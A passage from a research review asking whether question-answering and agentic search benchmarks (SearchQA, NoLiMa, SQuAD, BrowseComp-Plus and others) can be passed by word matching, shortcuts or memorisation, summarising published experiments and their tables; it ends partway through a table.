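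SearchQA's snippets already contain natural decoys, such as the irrelevant sentences that misled BERT in Pugaliya and colleagues' manual check, though nobody in this work added artificial ones.

### Facts that share no words with the question

In a popular test for language models, the needle in a haystack, a tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks about it. The question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can find it by matching those words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this cue by using needles and questions with almost no words in common.

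In one of their needles, a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Connecting the two requires knowing that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden. BM25 would give the needle no useful score, since "Dresden" doesn't occur in it. Some questions need a second link. For example, a question about who has been to Saxony would also require knowing that Dresden is in Saxony. The haystacks are book passages in random order. For lengths up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Modarressi and colleagues placed the needle at 26 different depths. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right name.

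They tested 12 models that accept at least 128,000 tokens. The table gives results for six of them and for GPT-4.1, which they added later. The short-text score is the average for texts of 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens, and the last column gives the longest text at which the model kept at least 85% of that score.

| Model | Short texts (%) | 32,000 tokens (%) | Longest text with 85% of short-text score |
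|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 79.8 | 16,000 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 69.7 | 8,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 48.2 | 2,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 42.7 | 2,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 29.8 | 4,000 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 87.9 | 18.7 | 2,000 |
| Command R+ | 90.9 | 7.4 | under 1,000 |

At 32,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, all of the original 12 models except GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored less than half of what they had on short texts. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 56.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 64.7%.

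Models that answer 97% of the questions in short texts can evidently recall where the Semper Opera House is and draw the conclusion. In longer texts, they lose the ability to find the needle. Modarressi and colleagues checked this by asking questions that repeat the needle's own words, and the models could then answer in long texts as well. When they instead added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's key word, scores fell further. So shared words were helping models in the usual version of the test, but misled them when they pointed to the wrong sentence.

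NoLiMa partly supports the relevance hypothesis. As on Quasar-T, much of the difficulty is in selecting the right text, and the remaining step is easy for a good model. But selecting that text depends on knowledge about the world.

### Newer models on NoLiMa

Reasoning before answering should help, because it can supply the missing words. A model that lists Dresden's landmarks has effectively rewritten the question to match the needle, as GPT-4's rewriting did to help BM25 on BRIGHT. When Modarressi and colleagues tested this on the ten hardest pairs of needle and question, asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step raised its score from 55.5% to 73.0% at 4,000 tokens, but only from 8.9% to 10.1% at 32,000. The best reasoning models of 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 99% to 100% on short texts and just under 59% at 32,000 tokens. GPT-4.1, which does not reason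 first, scored 45.4%.

Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025), in *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, tried to help a model by labeling the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, scored 94.7% at 250 tokens and 45.6% at 32,000. Adding definitions of categories of information to the instructions raised the score at 32,000 tokens to 49.9%, and marking the passages that fit those categories raised it to 52.4%. But the categories came from the keywords that Modarressi and colleagues had used to write the needles, so the labels revealed part of the answer. With general labels for people, places and organizations, the model scored 47.9%, slightly lower than with the definitions alone.

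Small models still do badly. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (November 2026) reports that two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, fall from 36.7% to 17.2% and from 30.6% to 4.0%, respectively, as the text grows from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. On a more ordinary question-answering task over the same lengths, Qwen2.5-7B falls only from 86.4% to 77.0% and Qwen3-4B from 85.2% to 75.4%. The paper's method, which uses the question to adjust how a model keeps track of word positions, raises Qwen2.5-7B's scores on the first task to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000.

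*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters, several times longer than 32,000 tokens, and requires models to cite the needle as evidence. One version adds a second needle that contradicts general knowledge.

### The parts of a model that find text by meaning

Studying the internals of language models is another way to examine whether finding text by meaning differs from matching words. A language model contains many attention heads, small components that each look back at earlier words and pass on information from them. Earlier studies identified "retrieval heads" by looking for heads that attend to a word in the needle just as the model copies it into the answer, so the method selects for heads that copy.

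Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, instead measured how much each head pushes the model toward the right answer. For a head looking at one earlier word, the contribution φ is

φ = α × (u · w)

Here α is the share of its attention that the head gives to the word, w is the vector that the head extracts from that word, and u is the direction that makes the model more likely to produce the answer. In one illustration, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". Head A gives it 30% of its attention but extracts nothing that favours "Yuki", so its φ is about 0. Head B gives it only 8% but has a φ of 1.3, so the new method selects B instead of A, which the older method would select. To score a head, Gema and colleagues add up φ over the needle's words and subtract the head's average contribution over an equally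 long stretch of the surrounding text.

They then disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing the signal that tells each head where to look with an average one. They tested the models on 800 other NoLiMa questions with texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answer. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Heads disabled | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
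| 5 highest by the new method | 0.321 |
| 50 highest by the new method | 0.000 |
| 50 highest by the older method | 0.292 |
| Randomly chosen heads, up to 50 | 0.358 to 0.402 |

After Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads, the model could still recall facts, such as which country Paris is in, and do addition and subtraction, so they had not simply broken it. Disabling 50 heads that push toward the right answer from text outside the needle did no harm.

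The result held in most of the six models tested, with scores near zero in five. But in the largest Gemma model, a simpler version of the method that uses only attention found more important heads. The experiment suggests that in these models, finding a fact by its meaning depends on heads that a search for copying mostly misses. Disabling those heads in Qwen3-8B also cut accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several texts, from 0.55 to 0.08, so the experiment doesn't show that they serve only questions without shared words.

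### Do tests on other datasets reveal shortcuts?

Decoys and NoLiMa both require someone to write new test material. A more common check avoids that work by training a system on one dataset, usually SQuAD, and testing it on another, such as SearchQA. It assumes that tricks learned from SQuAD won't work elsewhere. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*

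One study took five of the most downloaded question-answering models trained only on SQuAD, added several of its own, and ranked them all by how well they did on each of five other datasets, and then by how much they relied on five known shortcuts. Two of the shortcuts are word matching: choosing text that contains the question's keywords, and choosing text that shares many words with the question. To measure reliance, the study split SQuAD's validation questions by whether a shortcut can solve them, then compared each model's accuracy on the two groups. For example, a model that gets 90% right when the shortcut works and 72% when it doesn't loses a fifth of its accuracy.

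They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs on which two rankings agree about which model is better, minus the share on which the rankings disagree. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. In a separate experiment, they trained RoBERTa-Large, an improved version of BERT, on each dataset and measured how much accuracy it lost when the shortcuts didn't work.

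| Dataset | τ with ranking by all shortcuts | τ with ranking by keyword match | Accuracy lost after training on this dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.42 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.45 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 0.58 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | −0.09 | 16.2 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 0.20 | 3.2 |

Štefánik and colleagues give 0.81 for TriviaQA in one place and 0.87 in another. They credit AdversarialQA to Jia and Liang. NewsQA consists of questions about news articles.

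A SearchQA score is a poor guide to whether a SQuAD model relies on shortcuts. SearchQA's ranking of models agrees with the shortcut ranking on about 62% of pairs (τ = 0.25), compared with 50% by chance. Testing on more SQuAD questions raises agreement to 85%. Picking the model with the best Natural Questions or NewsQA score could mean choosing one that depends 23% more on shortcuts. For keyword match alone, no other dataset, including AdversarialQA, did better than SQuAD itself.

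Štefánik and colleagues suggest that format is the cause. SearchQA separates its snippets with special markers, and a SQuAD model that handles unfamiliar markers well can score higher for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Their comparison covers few models, so τ could change noticeably if a few of them swapped ranks.

The training result is more direct evidence for the relevance hypothesis. When shortcuts stopped working, the model trained on SearchQA lost about five times as much accuracy as the one trained on SQuAD, so SearchQA seems to teach systems to rely on them. It is less clear that *Jeopardy!* clues or search snippets are the reason. Training on TriviaQA has nearly the same effect, and these are the only two datasets in the table that rely on loose automatic labels. Natural Questions also starts from a search engine, but people marked its answers, and the model trained on it relied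 on shortcuts no more than the SQuAD model did. Štefánik and colleagues found that dataset size, text length and format did not reliably explain the difference in training, but they did not test label quality.

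## How many of the questions can be answered without reading the text properly?

Other researchers remove something instead of adding decoys to the text. They take away, for example, the question, the passage or the word order, and measure how much of a system's score remains.

### Removing the question or the passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained systems on five benchmarks with part of the input missing, a test called a partial-input baseline. To train passage-only systems, they paired each passage with a random question. To train question-only systems, they replaced the passage with gibberish that still contained the possible answers.

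Two of the benchmarks, the Children's Book Test and CNN, ask for a missing word. The first gives 20 sentences from a children's book and then the 21st with a gap, which the system fills from ten candidates. CNN gives a news article and a summary sentence with a name missing, and it replaces all names with codes so that a system can't use what it knows about them. Who-did-What removes a person's name from a sentence about the same event as the article. These are accuracies in percent, except for SQuAD, which is in F1:

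| Benchmark | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The fifth benchmark, bAbI, has 20 sets of machine-written questions with a vocabulary of 150 words. The passage-only system reached at least 50% on 14 of them and matched the full system on two, scoring 94% and 100%. Some sets are yes-or-no questions, though, where guessing gets half right.

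On the Children's Book Test, a simpler network did slightly better on missing verbs without the passage (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). Grammar and common sense are often enough to fill a gap in a sentence, so these questions need neither reading nor relevance ranking. Such shortcuts worked much less well on CNN and SQuAD, and Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD unusually carefully designed. This counts against the claim that all comprehension benchmarks are meaningless.

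But a low partial-input score doesn't count against the relevance hypothesis. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) cite the verdict on SQuAD as an example of reading too much into such a score. They used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a system decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code letter to each sentence, so that A with B meant "follows", for example, and A with F meant "contradicts". Neither letter gives the answer alone, so a partial-input baseline can't beat guessing, but a system that sees both letters can get every pair right without reading either sentence.

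Low question-only and passage-only scores don't rule out word matching, because it requires both the question and the passage. Both scores could be very low even if every SQuAD answer were in the sentence that shared the most words with the question.

### The first few words and the most similar sentence

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, looked for word matching more directly in 12 datasets. They gave BiDAF only the first one, two or four words of each question. They also checked whether the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system. The passage contains only one date, so "when" is enough to find the answer.

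They called a question hard if BiDAF scored zero on its first two words and the answer was outside the most similar sentence. The other questions were easy. The scores below are F1:

| Dataset | Full question | First four words | First word | Answer in most similar sentence (% of questions) | Hard questions (%) | F1 on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 44.6 | 14.9 | 76.3 | 15.7 | 45.2 |
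| NewsQA | 56.4 | 44.4 | 23.8 | 46.3 | 30.0 | 40.9 |
| TriviaQA | 49.3 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 59.8 | 32.5 |

SQuAD's paragraphs have about five sentences, so a random choice would give about 20%, far below 76.3%. TriviaQA's low figure fits the earlier finding that its questions share many words with the surrounding text but few with the answer sentence, so matching can find the right part of a document without finding the right sentence.

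The drop on hard questions comes partly from how they are defined. Questions that BiDAF answered from two words count as easy, so many of its successes fall outside the hard group. Some hard questions are also flawed. Sugawara and colleagues read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset and judged four of the hard SQuAD questions ambiguous, compared with one of the easy ones.

Even so, the hard questions did require more than the easy ones. Among the sound SQuAD questions, word matching was enough for 59% of the easy ones and 22% of the hard ones, and background knowledge was necessary for 23% of the easy ones and 48% of the hard ones. Hard questions also required combining sentences more often in ten of the 12 datasets, but not in SQuAD.

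Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, ran similar tests with BERT on five datasets, all of which include questions without an answer. They gave BERT the right paragraph for each Natural Questions item. QuAC's questions come from conversations about Wikipedia articles. The type rule in the table uses no trained reader and returns the first person in the text for "who", the first date for "when" and so on. All scores are F1.

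| Dataset | Full input | First word of question | No question | Type rule | Sentences in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 30.0 | 70.5 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 35.9 | 64.5 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 25.2 | 38.7 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 48.2 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 17.2 | 32.4 |

The score of 49.5 on SQuAD 2.0 without the questions is not strong evidence against the benchmark, because about half of its test questions have no answer and a system that always declines to answer scores about 50. On the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer, Kaushik and Lipton's passage-only system scored 14.8.

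BM25 does badly at finding passages for the real search queries in Natural Questions. But when BERT is given the right paragraph and only the first word of the question, it still gets two-thirds of its usual score. So who wrote a question helps predict how hard it is to find the right passage, but not how hard it is to answer the question once the passage is found.

Sen and Saffari also trained BERT on data in which they replaced 90% of the answers with random strings. It still scored 32.1 on SQuAD's answerable questions, compared with 78.5 normally, and they conclude that some questions are trivial. This is weak evidence, because the remaining 10% still contains thousands of correct examples and random errors don't teach a system any consistent wrong habit.

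Their test of negation is better evidence of what models learn from a dataset. They changed questions such as "Who invented the telescope?" to "Who didn't invent the telescope?" and measured how often BERT still gave the original answer. When trained on Natural Questions, it did so almost as often as before, with an F1 of 68.9 against the original answers, down from 73.5. When trained on SQuAD 2.0, it scored only 2.0, probably because it had learned to decline questions containing "n't" rather than to understand negation, since 85% of such questions in the SQuAD 2.0 training set have no answer.

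### How often one sentence is enough

Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, read 50 SQuAD questions and found that 49 had an answer in the paragraph. For 45 of these 49 (92%), one sentence was enough to answer the question. In TriviaQA, whose documents were far longer, 44 of 50 questions had an answer in the text. Of these, 28 needed one sentence, 14 needed two sentences, and 2 needed more.

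They then trained a strong reader, DCN+, on only the sentence containing the answer. Its F1 on SQuAD was 85.1, compared with 83.1 for whole paragraphs, so having to find the sentence lowered its score by only 2 points. SQuAD isn't a hard ranking task. TF-IDF alone ranked the answer sentence first for 81.2% of SQuAD questions, and a trained selector did so for 91.2%. On NewsQA, where texts average 20 sentences, TF-IDF did so for 49.8% of questions and the trained selector for 70.9%.

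A question that can be answered from one sentence can still require reading that sentence closely. One SQuAD sentence describes how Denver's defense sacked quarterback Cam Newton seven times and forced him into three turnovers. The question asks how many times the defense forced Newton into turnovers. The sentence contains both numbers, and the model DCN+ answered incorrectly even when given only that sentence.

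### Shuffling the words

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, tested ten datasets by damaging the text in 12 ways, each meant to remove the basis for one reading skill. If BERT answers a question correctly both before and after the damage, they infer that the question doesn't require that skill. But if BERT fails on the damaged text, another system might still succeed, so the failure doesn't prove that the skill is necessary.

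The table has results for three of the datasets. HotpotQA includes distracting paragraphs, and RACE has multiple-choice questions from English exams in China. SQuAD and HotpotQA scores are F1, and RACE scores are accuracy.

| What BERT receives | SQuAD | HotpotQA | RACE | Average share of original score, ten datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 91.5 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 100 |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | 53.7 | 66.8 | 95.4 |
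| Content words only | 80.7 | 56.2 | 62.0 | 89.2 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 43.1 | 59.7 | 78.5 |
| Only the sentence most like the question | 68.5 | 16.9 | 52.1 | 69.6 |
| All words of the text shuffled | 35.9 | 23.6 | 51.7 | 61.6 |

BERT kept 89.2% of its score on average when function words such as "of" and "by", which often mark who did what to whom, were removed. Some of the losses came from unfamiliar input, because BERT had trained on ordinary text. When Sugawara and colleagues also trained it on sentences with their words shuffled, its SQuAD score on such sentences rose from 62.1 to 82.4, only nine points below its original score. SQuAD therefore does little to test whether a system uses word order.

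The shuffling preserved some of the original word order. To keep the answer in one piece, Sugawara and colleagues cut each sentence into blocks as long as the answer and shuffled the blocks. For a four-word answer, the words within each four-word block stayed in order.

They also tested people on 20 SQuAD and 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly on normal text. When the words within each sentence were shuffled, people could solve 70% of the SQuAD questions, about the same as BERT. When all the words in each RACE passage were shuffled, people could solve 30% of the questions and BERT 75%. Some of BERT's advantage probably came from clues in the answer options. Given only the options, it got 34.9% of RACE questions right, compared with 25% for guessing.

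None of these studies tested SearchQA. The closest thing it has to a partial-input baseline is Dunn and colleagues' TF-IDF Max, which ignores the clue.

### Answering from memory

A system may also answer correctly because it memorized the answer in training. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) compares the test and training questions of three datasets. In a sample of 1,000 test questions from each, 32.5% in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions had a duplicate in the training data. For example, "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" is a test question, and "who played pink in the movie the wall" is a training question. Between 58% and 72% of the test answers also occurred as answers in training.

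They then scored several systems separately on repeated and new questions. FiD and DPR search Wikipedia for passages, while T5-11B and BART are language models that received no text. The two copying programs find the most similar training question and return its answer. These are exact-match scores on Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Question in training data | Only the answer in training data | Neither in training data |
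|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B, no text | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, no text | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying, dense vectors | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Copying, TF-IDF | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

The TF-IDF copying program gets 22.2% of the test right by matching words between test and training questions, without reading any evidence text. In Natural Questions, it is hard to find answers by matching words between questions and passages, but not by matching them between test and training questions. Lewis and colleagues expect common answers, such as countries and famous people, to be rarer among new questions, so the drop on those questions isn't only due to lost memorization.

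Lewis and colleagues did not study SearchQA. Splitting it by year rules out some accidental overlap, but a later year of *Jeopardy!* can include another question about Beethoven.

Training on SearchQA's own clues is a small part of what lets current language models answer without reading the snippets. The clues come from *Jeopardy!*, whose contestants answer without any text, so every clue tests knowledge even without the snippets that Dunn and colleagues added. A model trained on much of the web may have learned that Tolstoy wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi. Its training data may also include the J! Archive page from which Dunn and colleagues took the clue and its answer. They filtered such pages out of the snippets but couldn't keep them out of later models' training data.

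A model that can answer from memory may score high on SearchQA without matching or reading. Testing it on the clues alone would measure how much it gets from memory. Only the improvement from adding the snippets could count as evidence that it uses them, and that improvement could come from either matching or reading.

### A 2026 audit of multiple-choice benchmarks

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) gave three language models only the answer options for up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Models do well on some benchmarks this way, and researchers usually treat that as proof of a shortcut. Balepur and colleagues also asked the models to guess the missing question, and counted a shortcut only if the models chose the right option and the guessed question differed from the real one.

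If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink container. Or it might guess that the question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to recycle, and answer on that basis.

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the options-only score suggested that 83% of questions had shortcuts, but this check lowered the estimate to 6%. The 6% is approximate because GPT-5, which judged whether the guessed and real questions matched, agreed with human labels 82% of the time.

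This more lenient standard suits most of these benchmarks, which test knowledge. It would not suit a reading test, because a model that reconstructs the question from the options and answers it from memory has shown knowledge without reading the passage.

Balepur and colleagues also searched the web for the questions and found 47% of those in TruthfulQA. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, ten language models averaged 85% on the questions that were online and 75% on the rest. On TruthfulQA, the models scored 76% on the online questions and 78% on the rest.

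### Does a system that could take a shortcut do so?

If a system reliably answers a question without the word order, the question doesn't require word order, though the system may still use word order when it is available. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which examines language models as judges of why AI agents fail, similarly distinguishes cues that exist in the data from cues that a model uses. The relevance hypothesis is about both tasks and systems, and removal tests support only the part about tasks.

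Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models that can answer without the context actually ignore it, using sentence pairs from SNLI and a related dataset. A RoBERTa model that saw only the second sentence of SNLI pairs got 70% right, and one that saw both got 91%. They took examples that a cruder model could solve, most of them from the second sentence alone, and rewrote the first part so that the correct answer changed. In one pair, the first sentence described a girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicted the second, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". They changed the first sentence so that the ox carried the girl through the Sahara, and the second sentence then followed from it.

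A model that ignored the first sentence would get all 600 rewritten examples wrong. The full RoBERTa model got 75% to 90% right for most types of change, but only 42% when the correct answer changed from "neither" to "follows". So it mostly used both sentences, even though the second alone was often enough to answer the original examples, but in some cases it relied on patterns it had learned from the second sentence.

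Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, ran a larger test on ten datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA. They kept the question, swapped in a passage from another example and counted how often the system changed its answer. An attentive system should switch to "no answer". Systems' reliance on partial input depended mainly on the dataset, a less reassuring result than Srikanth and Rudinger's. On tasks that involve comparing two sentences, giving GPT-3 more worked examples raised its accuracy but made it less likely to change its answer after a swap.

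## Can today's search-agent benchmarks be passed with word matching?

Most of the systems described so far received a text or searched only once. A search agent is a language model that sends queries to a search tool, reads the results and decides what to search for next. In 2026, several research teams gave such agents tools that only match words, and some of these agents did as well as agents with neural retrievers. But scores also depend heavily on how well the language model chooses search words and reads the results, so this finding supports the relevance hypothesis less than it seems to.

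### How a search agent works

*Project Greenhouse* (2026) defines agentic search as models using search tools in loops. The tool can be BM25, a dense retriever, a web search service or grep, a command that lists the lines in a set of files that contain a given string. The program around the model, called the harness, runs the searches and controls how much of each result the model gets. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, describe each round t as follows:

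C_t = [I, x, y_0, O_0, …, y_(t−1), O_(t−1)]

y_t ~ π(· | C_t)

The context C_t consists of the instructions I, the question x, the model's earlier outputs y and the search results O that they produced. The model π uses this context to generate its next output, y_t, which is either another query or the final answer. ActiveQA's rewriter received only x. It wrote its 20 versions of a clue without seeing any search results, so it could not correct a bad query.

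In Vuong and colleagues' own harness, a dense retriever picks 300 passages for each query. A ColBERT-style model, which compares texts word by word, then ranks them and extracts a short snippet from each of the top ten. The agent receives only these snippets. Vuong and colleagues argue that finding the relevant text within a passage is a matching problem, which a retrieval model can solve more efficiently than a language model. Their argument resembles the relevance hypothesis, but it covers only one step, since the agent still has to decide what to look for.

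### BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions designed so that no single search finds the answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026) turns part of it into a test with a fixed collection of documents, so researchers can change the search method and keep everything else the same. It has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, which average about 5,200 words. Each question comes with a list of the documents needed to answer it, 6.1 on average. A language model judges whether the final answer means the same as the reference.

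One question asks for the school that an artist mentioned in an interview in November 2019. The clues are that the artist called their style "eclectic" and social media "dangerous", released something in 2019, and grew up in a town of about 114,000 people whose name was first spelled the modern way around 1316. No single document is likely to contain all the clues.

A single round of word matching answers few of these questions correctly. In *GrepSeek*, Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. It answered 0.4% of the questions correctly with no search and 9.2% when given the top three BM25 results for each question. After training to search repeatedly with BM25, it reached 26.6%.

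The model matters more than the number of searches. In the original BrowseComp-Plus tests, using BM25, the open-source agent Search-R1 scored 3.86% and GPT-5 scored 55.9%. Giving GPT-5 a dense retriever raised its score to 70.1%.

### Pi-Serini: a better-configured BM25

Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, suspected that the BM25 agents had done badly because of poor settings. Their agent, Pi-Serini, has three tools:

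- A search tool runs a BM25 query and stores up to 1,000 ranked documents, but shows the model excerpts from only the first five.
- A browsing tool shows more of a stored ranking without a new search.
- A reading tool opens one document, 200 lines at a time by default.

The instructions tell the model to prefer short keyword searches to long natural-language ones. Each question has a 300-second limit, and after 210 seconds the harness tells the model to stop searching and answer.

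The table compares Pi-Serini with the earlier agents. Hsu and colleagues rescored the earlier agents' answers with their own judge, so GPT-5's scores differ slightly from those above. "Evidence retrieved" is the share of the listed documents that appeared anywhere in the search results, and "evidence shown" is the share from which the model saw at least an excerpt. The earlier agents received five results per search and saw all of them, so their two figures are the same.

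| Agent | Searches per question | Evidence retrieved (%) | Evidence shown (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent, GPT-5, BM25 | 23.2 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 58.3 |
| Earlier agent, GPT-5, dense retriever | 21.7 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 73.0 |
| Pi-Serini, GPT-5 | 11.1 | 90.5 | 62.7 | 74.6 |
| Pi-Serini, GPT-5.5 | 13.5 | 94.7 | 73.6 | 83.1 |
| Pi-Serini, Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.8 | 81.2 | 43.3 | 69.8 |
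| Pi-Serini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.1 | 94.5 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| Pi-Serini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 58.2 | 54.8 |

With GPT-5, Pi-Serini answered 74.6% of the questions, compared with 58.3% for the earlier BM25 agent and 73.0% for the one with a dense retriever. So an agent that searches by word matching alone can match or beat one that uses a dense retriever. The comparison doesn't show that BM25 is as good as a dense retriever, though, because the harness changed too, and Hsu and colleagues did not try a dense retriever inside Pi-Serini. In the earlier harness, where only the retriever differed, the dense retriever was ahead by 14.7 points with GPT-5 and by 15.5 with OpenAI's o3.

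Much of the improvement came from changing BM25's two constants. Hsu and colleagues used k = 25 and b = 1, while Anserini, their search software, defaults to k = 0.9 and b = 0.4, which suits short texts. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count 1.7 times as much as one occurrence with the default and 7.4 times as much with the new setting. That helps in long documents, where a name that occurs ten times is probably the subject and a name that occurs once may be a passing mention. On 100 of the questions, the new setting raised GPT-5.4's score from 64% to 82%. They picked the setting by testing combinations on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, so some of the test questions were also used for tuning. The 100 questions also seem to be easier than the rest, since the same system scored 73.3% on all 830.

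### The same documents, different scores

Using the same BM25 program, Claude Haiku 4.5 retrieved 94.1% of the evidence and GPT-5.5 retrieved 94.7%. But Haiku answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 83.1%, so retrieving the documents doesn't by itself determine the score.

"Retrieved" is a generous measure because it counts every document a search stores, including those the model never sees. Each search stored 1,000 documents, or 1% of the collection, so Haiku's 31.8 searches per question could have covered up to 32% of it, and GPT-5.5's 13.5 searches up to 13%. The models rarely looked beyond the results they were shown, using the browsing tool less than once per question on average. When Hsu and colleagues increased the number of stored results from 5 to 1,000 in a test with GPT-5.4, the share of evidence retrieved rose from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share shown to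 the model never exceeded 74.7%.

The models also saw different amounts of evidence, which explains part of the gap between their scores. GPT-5.5 saw 73.6% of the evidence documents and Haiku saw 58.2%. But the amount of evidence seen does not match the order of the scores either. GPT-5 saw only 4.5 points more evidence than Haiku and scored 19.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.7 saw only 43.3% of the evidence and scored 15 points higher than Haiku.

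How a model uses the excerpts must therefore matter a great deal, unless the stronger models already knew some of the answers. Hsu and colleagues did not test their models without search, so memory may explain part of the difference.

Hsu and colleagues compared the searches of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on the interview question. GPT-5.5 began with the quoted words "eclectic" and "dangerous", then guessed that the town was Warrington. When that failed, it searched for the town using the population and the year 1316, and found Crawley. It tried and rejected one performer from Crawley before finding the right artist, the songwriter Dani Sylvia. Opus 4.7's first search returned a page about the musician Renato Paris. Most of its later searches were about him or the Italian city of Forlì, whose population and name it checked against the clues. Hsu and colleagues fault Opus 4.7 for building on this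 weak match instead of trying other readings of the clues.

Both models searched with BM25, but GPT-5.5 did better because it noticed that the documents did not fit the question and went back to a clue it had not yet used. ActiveQA could do neither. Pi-Serini's queries are often strings of keywords, like ActiveQA's rewrites, but the model writes them after working out what a useful document would say. On BRIGHT, BM25 also did much better after GPT-4 had reasoned about the query.

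The same pattern appears when agents search computer code. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) tested one model on the same tasks with grep, a word index or a dense index, and measured how often it edited exactly the right files. That share varied by only about 0.04 across tools, but ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across models on a subset of 30 tasks. The retrievers did perform differently on individual queries. BM25 beat the dense one on 21% to 24% of them, but no classifier or language model could tell from a query which would do better.

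### Searching with grep

Grep does even less than BM25, since it finds exact strings without ranking them. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with vector search, which uses a dense retriever, on 116 questions about long chat histories. The researchers ran each of five models in their own harness, Chronos, and in a command-line coding agent from the model's developer. When the search results went straight into the model's context, grep beat vector search in all ten comparisons, by 1.7 to 23.3 points.

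In five of those comparisons, the grep agent did not depend on word matching alone, because Chronos gives the model the 15 best results of a vector search before the first search. Sen and colleagues describe no such step for the command-line agents, and grep also won with those agents, by 2 to 20 points.

The order is less stable than the first experiment suggests. When the harness saved the results to a file that the model had to open, vector search won five of the ten comparisons. GPT-5.4's grep score in OpenAI's Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2%. A second experiment added growing amounts of irrelevant conversation. Its last step used the complete chat histories, apparently the same condition as in the first experiment, but the scores were often very different:

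| Model and harness | Grep, first experiment | Vector, first experiment | Grep, second experiment | Vector, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
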